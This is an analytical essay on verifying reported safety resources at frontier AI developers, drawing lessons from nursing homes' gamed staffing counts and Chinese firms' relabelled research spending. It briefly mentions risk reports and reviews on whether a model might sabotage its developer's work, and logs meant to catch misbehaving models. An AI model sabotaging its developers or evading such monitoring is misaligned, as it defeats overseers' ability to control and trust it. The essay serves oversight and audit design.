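In 1998, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees American nursing homes, launched a public website for comparing them. It added ratings of one to five stars in 2008, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. Staffing is one part of the rating.

Until April 2018, CMS based the staffing stars on each home's own staff count for the two weeks before its inspection. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* reported that nobody verified these counts, and that homes could sometimes anticipate inspections and bring in extra workers. Even an accurate count could therefore overstate a home's usual staffing.

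The evidence that homes gamed the old system is indirect, because researchers had no payroll data to compare with the counts. *Under pressure* examined what happened when CMS changed the number of nursing hours a home needed for each star. Homes at risk of losing a star tended to report more staff afterwards, but the reported increases were not associated with fewer bedsores, which staff can help prevent by moving patients regularly. Some homes may have reported staff they didn't have, while others may have hired too few people or deployed them too poorly to make a difference.

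Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, studied 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013, using ratings, finances and residents' complaints. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* reports that at least 6 per cent had inflated their self-reported measures, and that these were mostly large, for-profit homes with the most to gain. A home with three stars from inspectors could reach five through the numbers it supplied. Staffing was only one of the self-reported measures, so the 6 per cent figure does not show how many homes inflated their staffing counts.

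### The switch to payroll records

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required nursing homes to submit staffing data based on payroll and other auditable records. Homes had to start submitting it on 1 July 2016, according to AAPC's *Get Ready Now for New PBJ Electronic Staffing Data Submission*. CMS began using the data for its ratings in April 2018, eight years after the law passed.

CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) sets out the current procedure:

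1. The home gives every worker, including agency staff, a unique ID number that doesn't reveal their name.
2. For each worker and each day, it reports the hours it paid for and one of 40 job codes, such as registered nurse or nurse aide.
3. It submits the data within 45 days of the end of each quarter, by hand or straight from its payroll software.
4. CMS works out how many residents the home had each day from the clinical assessments that homes must file, and calculates staff hours per resident.
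5. An audit contractor compares some homes' reported hours with their payroll, invoices and contracts.

The rules sometimes sacrifice accuracy for a figure that an auditor can check. If a salaried nurse works ten hours but the home pays her for eight, the home reports eight. The home must also deduct half an hour for a meal from every full shift, even if the nurse worked through her break. CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that payroll can't show how much of a break someone spent working, and that homes differ in whether they pay for breaks.

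If a nursing home misses the reporting deadline or submits incomplete data, CMS gives it one star for the quarter. It fails an audit if its reported hours differ significantly from its payroll, or if it doesn't send the requested documents. By contrast, an AI company loses almost nothing if it leaves the AI Safety Index's question about safety staff blank.

### How much the old figures overstated

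KFF Health News analysed more than 14,000 nursing homes and found that payroll data showed lower staffing than the homes' old reports at 7 in 10 of them, with an average decrease of 12 per cent. A study by Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski of 15,399 homes, using data from April 2017 to March 2018, also found that 70 per cent had reported more staff under the old system. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's.

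CMS discouraged the comparison because the two systems covered different periods and counted hours differently. A nursing home trade group likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. Grabowski thought the comparison was worthwhile, but in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), he attributed the gap partly to a real increase in staffing around inspections.

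Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured that extra staffing using payroll data for over 15,000 homes from 2017 to 2019. They compared each home's staffing near an inspection with its staffing one to three months away, adjusting for differences between years, months and days of the week. On the day before an inspection ended, nurses' hours were 8.0 per cent above average and aides' hours were 3.4 per cent above. The day after it ended, both returned to normal or slightly below.

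Together, those increases add about 17 hours a day at a home that averages 322 nursing hours, or roughly 5 per cent. Even if homes had sustained that peak for the full two weeks, it would account for less than half of the 12 per cent gap. But a half-hour meal break is another 6 per cent of an eight-hour shift, so a home that used to count paid breaks and brought in extra staff for inspections could show most of the gap without having reported a false number. This is rough arithmetic, and some homes probably did lie, but the 12 per cent gap doesn't measure how much they lied.

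### Bad days behind a good average

The daily records also revealed shortages that a two-week average had hidden. KFF Health News found that a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work in the last three months of 2017. At an average home, each worker cared for nearly twice as many residents on the worst-staffed days as on the best-staffed days. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends, and registered nurse staffing was 38 per cent lower.

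Some of this variation may be harmless. The trade group pointed out that homes run fewer activities at weekends and more relatives visit. But residents still need help with washing, dressing and eating then, and CMS considered the problem serious enough to add weekend staffing to its ratings in July 2022.

Many nursing homes kept their star rating in 2018 even though their measured staffing was lower in the better data, because CMS rated homes against each other.

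### What homes can still get wrong

Nursing homes still reported inaccurate staffing figures under payroll reporting. For *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General checked registered nurses' hours for March 2024. In 45 of 100 sampled items, the home's records did not support the hours it had reported, and in two more the home supplied no documents. The inspectors estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 unsupported hours nationwide, or 5 per cent of all hours, affecting 42 per cent of the nurses.

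Many of these errors look like carelessness. LeadingAge (2026), an association of aged-care providers, lists hours that nobody worked and nurses without a proper licence, but also meal breaks, training time and hours that homes forgot to include. Some errors cancel out, so the national total is more reliable than the entry for any one nurse.

According to *OIG Sees Much Room for Improvement in PBJ Reporting* (Connole, 2026), CMS agreed to two of the inspectors' four recommendations. It has not agreed to have its auditor verify that homes corrected the problems found in earlier audits.

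Job categories are harder to check than hours. CMS tells homes to report each person under their primary role, and to use a "reasonable methodology" for dividing the hours of aides who also cook or clean. In the manual's example, an aide works 7.5 hours: 5.5 on care, one on cooking and one on cleaning. If the home reported all 7.5 hours as care, it would overstate her care work by more than a third, but the total would still match her payslip.

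Definitions can also distort a comparison even when every record is correct. CMS publishes each home's staff turnover but leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days, so a nurse who quits after a week doesn't count as having left. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recalculated turnover from payroll data with those people included. By the end of the study period, the official definition excluded 46 per cent of new nursing hires. A home's ranking depended heavily on the definition used. When homes were ranked in ten equal groups, only 30 per cent stayed in the same group under both definitions. The broader definition was no better at predicting residents' health, so CMS hadn't necessarily chosen the wrong one.

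### Relabelled research spending in China

Overstating an aide's care work is a small case of relabelling. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), the economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated how common relabelling was among companies with far more money at stake. They studied InnoCom, a programme that gives companies a lower rate of corporate income tax if they spend enough on research and development, measured as a percentage of sales. The threshold varies with the size of the company. A company just below it can gain a lot by reporting slightly more research spending.

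Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and the research threshold is 3 per cent of sales, or 30 million yuan. It spends 25 million on research and 60 million on other administrative costs, such as management and offices. It could qualify by spending 5 million more on research, or by reporting 5 million of its office costs as research.

| | Reported research | Other administrative costs |
|---|---|---|
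| Before | 25 million | 60 million |
| After doing more research | 30 million | 60 million |
| After relabelling | 30 million | 55 million |

The research figure is the same in both cases, so the economists had to look at the other costs as well. In outline, they worked in three steps:

1. They used tax records to see whether unusually many companies reported just enough research to qualify. A cluster just above the threshold suggests that companies were responding to the tax cut, but the response could still be real research.
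2. They checked whether other administrative costs were lower among companies just above the threshold. Real research gives a company no reason to cut its office costs at exactly that point, so a sudden drop there suggests relabelling.
3. They built a mathematical model of a company choosing between real research, relabelling and paying the normal tax rate. They then found the version of the model that best matched the data and used it to calculate how much research was relabelled.

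Chen and colleagues' published estimate attributes 24.2 per cent of reported research and development to relabelling. Their draft revised in 2019 attributed 30 per cent of the *increase* in reported research to it. The two percentages have different bases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the problem shrank. Both depend on the model, and neither shows which companies relabelled their costs.

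Suárez Serrato told the Duke Chronicle that companies were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018). His team estimated that about three quarters of the reported research was real, and that doubling research would raise productivity by 9 per cent. The tax cut increased research, but by less than the reported figures suggested.

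### People on the payroll, work in the category

A payroll check would not have caught this relabelling, because the managers in the example existed, the company paid them, and its total costs were correct. Payroll records can show that an employer paid a real person for eight hours, but an auditor needs other evidence, such as work schedules, project records or interviews, to find out what that person did in those hours.

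Nursing homes' staffing figures are easier to check than AI companies' because many of the staff categories depend on qualifications recorded outside the home. States license registered nurses, so an auditor can discover that a home has reported an unlicensed worker as a nurse. No one licenses AI safety researchers, so a company can quickly give an engineer that title, and its payroll records will show the new title.

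### How well the comparison fits AI companies

| | Nursing homes | Chinese companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 15,000 | Enough for statistical analysis | Nine in the AI Safety Index |
| Favoured category | Staff hours, in 40 job codes | Research and development | Safety work, with no agreed definition |
| Reward for a higher figure | More stars | Lower tax | Mostly reputation |
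| Main way to game it | Extra staff for inspections | Relabelled costs | Probably relabelled staff or compute |

There are too few frontier developers to use the statistical methods that worked in China. If three AI companies each reported spending just over a required minimum on safety, no statistical test could show whether they had relabelled costs, budgeted carefully or met the minimum by chance. But an auditor could examine every frontier developer closely each year, whereas CMS's contractor can examine only some of the 15,000 nursing homes.

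The lack of a definition is a bigger problem. Z.ai's two headcounts could both have been accurate, because only the first included post-training staff. A regulator could write a standard list of safety jobs, as CMS did for jobs in nursing homes. The list would make companies easier to compare, but the turnover study suggests their ranking could depend on which jobs the regulator included.

AI companies also have less reason to cheat now, because almost nobody rewards them for a large safety figure. But if a government made the one-third target proposed by Bengio and colleagues compulsory, a company slightly below it would be tempted to relabel other spending as safety, like a Chinese company slightly below its research threshold. The 24 per cent estimate can't be used to predict how much of the reported safety spending would be relabelled, but the share could well be higher, since safety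 is a vaguer category than research.

A minimum might still do less harm than a ranking. The Chinese study's simulations suggested that a threshold works better than a tax credit where relabelling is common. A likely reason is that a credit rewards every extra yuan a company relabels, while a threshold gives it no reason to relabel more once it qualifies. A ranking of AI companies by safety spending would work more like the credit, because each extra relabelled engineer could move a company up.

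Nursing homes' behaviour around inspections also shows the risk of relying on short reporting periods. Anthropic's 6 per cent estimate for safety compute covered a single week. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose a flattering week, but a company that picks its own week could run its largest safety experiments then. Figures for every week of the year would be much harder to manipulate, as CMS found when it replaced two weeks of self-reported staffing data with daily payroll records.

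## How an auditor could check a safety headcount, budget or testing period

Before opening any records, an auditor of a frontier developer would need to know what the company means by safety work.

### Six correct answers from one payroll

Suppose a developer employs 4,000 people, including 1,000 technical staff. Of the technical staff, 30 do alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Another 50 test models for dangerous capabilities or research safeguards, and 120 work on product safety and security.

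| What the company counts as safety | Staff | Share of technical staff | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 30 | 3% | 0.75% |
| Also dangerous-capability testing and safeguards research | 80 | 8% | 2% |
| Also product safety and security | 200 | 20% | 5% |

Every figure matches the payroll, but the highest percentage is almost 27 times the lowest. An auditor could confirm both the company's claim that a fifth of its technical staff work on safety and a critic's claim that below 1 per cent of all staff do.

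A reporting standard would have to fix:

- the categories, with a separate number for each;
- the total to divide by, or a requirement to give both totals;
- how to count people who split their time, and whether contractors count;
- the period, preferably an average over a quarter instead of a single day;
- what a company must do when it changes its categories.

It matters most that companies report each category of staff separately. If the standard had one official definition of safety staff, people would argue about whether it should include security, and companies would have a reason to reclassify staff. If a company instead reports three categories of 30, 50 and 120 people, and the 120 work in security, readers who don't consider security part of safety can leave them out.

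Some jobs will still be hard to classify. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might belong in safeguards research or in product safety. The standard could let the company choose but require it to recalculate the previous year's figures whenever it changed the classification. With such a rule, readers could have compared Z.ai's two headcounts, which covered different teams.

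### The record behind each figure

| Measure | Main record | Who holds it | Likely distortion | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Payroll and team lists | Human resources | Relabelled staff | Project records and interviews |
| Compute | Logs of jobs run on the chips | Infrastructure team | Capability work labelled as safety | Cloud bills and the plans for the largest jobs |
| Budget | Ledger of costs by team | Finance department | A generous share of common costs | The audited total for research |
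| Testing time | Dated logs of access and tests | Company and outside evaluators | Days spent on early versions | The evaluators' own logs |

The best cross-checks use records from a second organisation, because the company can't easily alter them.

### Headcount

The auditor would start by comparing the payroll with the team lists. This takes little expertise and would expose invented employees, people who had already left, and vacancies counted as staff.

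To detect whether a company has simply renamed a team, for example by calling its infrastructure team "safety infrastructure", an auditor needs evidence of what people did, such as the code they wrote, the projects they worked on and what they say in interviews. Comparing the months before and after a transfer would be especially useful, because people whose team was only renamed would still be doing the same work. An auditor could check Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety work in this way.

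A company could also move people onto the safety team just for the day of the count, as nursing homes bring in extra staff for inspections. An auditor who checked the team list for every month would see that those people were there only briefly.

In the example, only 80 people work in the first two categories, so the auditor could examine all of them. At two hours each, this would take one person about a month. A sample would be quicker but much less accurate. If the auditor picked 20 of the 80 at random and found that 15 mainly did safety work, the true number among all 80 could easily be from about 45 to 70.

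### Compute

A cluster is a large group of connected chips, and the software that schedules its jobs can log who started each one, when, on how many chips and for how long. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are a second record of total chip use.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips is available for a week, or 1.68 million chip-hours. The logs account for 1.5 million chip-hours, and staff have labelled 100,000 of those as safety. That is 6.0 per cent of the compute available, or 6.7 per cent of the compute used. The 180,000 chip-hours missing from the logs are nearly twice the safety total. They may be idle time and repairs, but the auditor would have to confirm that.

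The labels are harder to check than the total. The auditor should start with the largest safety jobs, read the plan that staff wrote before each one, and find out what happened to the results. If a "safety" run mainly produced a better coding model for customers, the label is probably wrong. The auditor should check some unlabeled jobs too, since honest staff may forget to add the label. The auditor, not the company, should choose which weeks to examine.

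Companies may not have the necessary logs in one place. Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical AI development. The company wants these records so it can catch theft, sabotage and misbehaving models, but an auditor could also use them to measure safety spending if they included the reason for each job.

### Certifying how a company uses its chips

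Researchers also want ways to verify compute use without trusting the company's logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "compute accounting" for the broader task of systematically tracking computing power to confirm that a company used it as described. They consider this technically difficult and expect less thorough audits to take claims about compute largely on trust.

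| Technique | Status | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checking which model produced an output | Anthropic has a working prototype | The company ran the model it says it ran |
| Signing internal model traffic | Anthropic uses it | Nobody altered the text passing between systems |
| Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a chip | Tested on small systems not in commercial use | An auditor can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets |
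| Cryptographic "proof of training" | Proposed for audits | A training run happened as described |
| Hardware that certifies its own activity | Proposed for audits | The company has not hidden or altered its use of chips |

The first two results come from one of Anthropic's security "moonshots". Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the prototype works on the systems that serve its models, and that signing had already detected one rare, harmless fault. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

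Even if all five techniques worked perfectly, they would not show how much compute goes to safety, because they verify what a chip did and not why. Two teams could run identical code, one to find out whether a model can write cyberattacks and the other to make it better at writing them. The techniques could confirm the total compute used and show that no jobs were missing, but an auditor would still have to read the plans and talk to the researchers to learn what each job was for.

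### Budget

A company's ledger records each cost and usually the team that incurred it. Salaries are fairly easy to assign to a team, but shared costs such as offices, managers and chips leave more room for choice. Suppose the safety teams use 5 million chip-hours in a year. Safety compute comes to $10 million if the company values each chip-hour at the $2 it costs to provide, or $30 million if it uses the $6 it could charge a customer.

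The auditor should therefore check that the company uses the same price for every team, and that the teams' budgets add up to the total in its accounts. A company that used $6 for safety and $2 for everyone else would fail the first check. Relabelling of the kind seen in China would pass both, because it doesn't change the total. To detect it, the auditor would need the same project records and interviews as for a headcount.

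### What share offerings and annual reports add

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish audited annual accounts, so an outside auditor has already checked their total spending on research and development. American accounting rules require companies to disclose that total but not to separate safety research from the rest, so a company may never have calculated what it spends on safety.

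Anthropic is the clearest case, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and AI is its whole business. The $9.74 billion that R&D World reported for Anthropic's research and development covers only half a year, and interim figures usually get a lighter review instead of a full audit. Anthropic may also have no safety figure to give an auditor, because it doesn't plan or assess its compute by workload. Alphabet and Meta publish audited research totals every year, but those totals include products that have little to do with frontier models.

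From the 2027 financial year, American rules will require listed companies to break down their main expenses by type, such as staff pay. The breakdown won't reveal safety spending, because a safety researcher's salary and a product engineer's are the same type of expense.

A company could voluntarily include a safety figure in its annual report, which would be better than publishing it in a blog post. If the figure were in the audited accounts, the company's auditor, who already has access to the ledger and payroll, would have to test it. A figure in the descriptive part of the report would get much less scrutiny, though investors could still sue if it were seriously misleading.

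### Testing time

To check a testing period, the auditor needs five dates, shown here for an invented model.

| Event | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Testers get an early version | 1 March | Access log |
| Testers get the final version | 20 March | Access log |
| Managers approve the release | 24 March | Decision record |
| Testers finish their last test | 26 March | Evaluation log |
| The company releases the model | 27 March | Public announcement |

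The company could say that it tested the model for 25 days. The logs would confirm this, but they would also show that testers had the final version for only six days and that managers approved the release before the tests ended. The early approval is more worrying than the short time with the final version, and the number of days alone would not reveal it.

The auditor would also have to confirm that the "final version" was the one customers received. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models. For outside testing, the evaluators' logs are a second record of when they had access. If the company says that a laboratory had access from 1 March but the laboratory first logged in successfully on 9 March, the auditor can ask what caused the delay.

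Testing time is probably the cheapest of the four measures to audit, because computers record most of the dates automatically and the auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as safety.

### Four levels of assurance

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but an audit can range from a few interviews to permanent access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit justifies. Their paper covers safety and security in general, and the table's last column applies the levels to safety resources.

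| Level | Length and rough cost | Access that bears on resources | What it could establish about resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Organisation chart, list of key staff, written statements | A safety team exists and has a leader; its size is mostly taken on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Compute allocation records, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews | Headcount, testing dates and a rough compute share, if the company is honest |
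| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; detailed compute accounts | All four measures, all year round, with most concealment detected |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice | The same, even if the company tries hard to deceive |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if large investments began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

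AAL-2 would be enough for most questions about resources. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and can find carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A company is more likely to define safety staff loosely than to forge its payroll. A headcount audit could also cost far less than $1 million, because it wouldn't need some of the expensive parts of AAL-2, such as technical access to models.

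The paper's 48 authors know the subject well, but some work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. Five, including the lead author, Miles Brundage, belong to AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. Two are from SaferAI, and others work for the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company, or the product-testing business UL Solutions. The paper lists these affiliations and says that most authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

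Some of the paper's recommendations would restrict auditors. It proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, limits on how much an auditor can earn from one client, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. The authors' interests give more reason to doubt their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, than to doubt their account of what auditors need to see.

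### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic already lets outsiders review some of its confidential safety documents. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk justified. Anthropic aims to have outside experts review these reports publicly.

Anthropic picks the reviewers. The original text of version 3 only required it to consult its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic's April 2026 revision requires the Trust to approve the choice and lets it request a review itself. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's newsletter, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

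Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, sets these terms:

- Reviewers and their managers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff.
- They see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights.
- Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions for the public are reasonable.
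- They may criticise the company freely but can't disclose confidential details, such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

A review is required only if the report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's own leaders or the Trust decide whether the omissions are important.

METR has completed several reviews anyway, the first before version 3. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) had similar access in March for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work.

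The May review is the most useful example for checking a headcount. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and judged the report's evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A company's staff figures could easily contain a similar small counting error, which readers could not find from the published total alone.

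None of these reviews was an audit of safety resources. A reviewer could bring up staffing if a shortage made a model riskier, and headcount isn't among the policy's examples of confidential details. But the reviewer would have nothing to compare the headcount with, since Anthropic promises only "sufficient resources". GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap. If it did, the yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures might include a specific figure for staffing or investment.

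According to its roadmap, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase of its moonshots in May 2026, from 15 May to 30 September, so that it could use "the relevant resources" for broader security improvements. It said this would do more for safety, which is plausible. With dated team lists, an auditor could see how many people moved and whether they went to the broader security work.

### Who pays the auditor

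An auditor who depends on the company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself preferred pooled or government funding.

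According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed but did use free access to Anthropic's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

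These are serious problems for judgements about risk, where a friendly evaluator might give the company the benefit of the doubt. They matter less for a headcount or a testing date, because a second auditor could repeat the check and should get nearly the same answer. An ordinary accounting firm with no ties to the AI industry could do most of the work and hire a specialist to judge the doubtful job categories. Payment is still a problem, since accounting firms also want to keep their clients. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without depending on the company. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal on funding by 15 December.

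### Cost and trade secrets

The largest developers could easily afford $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. The shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI is a bigger obstacle than cost. Smaller companies could reasonably ask for something simpler, such as a check of only the headcount and testing dates.

Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, because an auditor who works for several developers could leak one company's plans to another. Companies preparing to merge sometimes limit a similar risk by having a separate team study the other company's secrets in an isolated computer system and keeping its members out of decisions where that knowledge would be improper. An AI auditor could read the job logs on the company's premises and publish only a range for safety's share of compute, such as 5 to 7 per cent, so that rivals would not learn the total.

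The company's power to redact the findings needs firm limits. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic could not veto METR's publications and could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. But METR wrote in November that Anthropic had been entitled to redact any non-public information from its study of research speed. The study began two months before the October announcement, which may explain the broader terms. Under such broad terms, a company could remove an embarrassing headcount from an audit, though the auditor could still disclose the redaction.

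Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. Companies that leave the AI Safety Index's question about safety teams blank would then have a reason to answer it, because a blank answer would count against them.

### Box-ticking

An audit can confirm that 80 people work on safety without showing that they achieve anything. Checking all four measures together helps. For example, if headcount doubles while the safety teams' compute stays the same, the auditor should ask what the new people are doing.

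Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company try to verify or disprove its specific safety claims, and publish the result. The proposal concerns the risk that AI systems secretly work against their developers, but the method would also work for claims about safety resources. For example, if a company said "Our biological-risk team had the final model for 20 business days", an auditor with the access logs could quickly disprove the claim if it were false. An auditor should decline to certify "We invest heavily in safety" because it is too vague to disprove.
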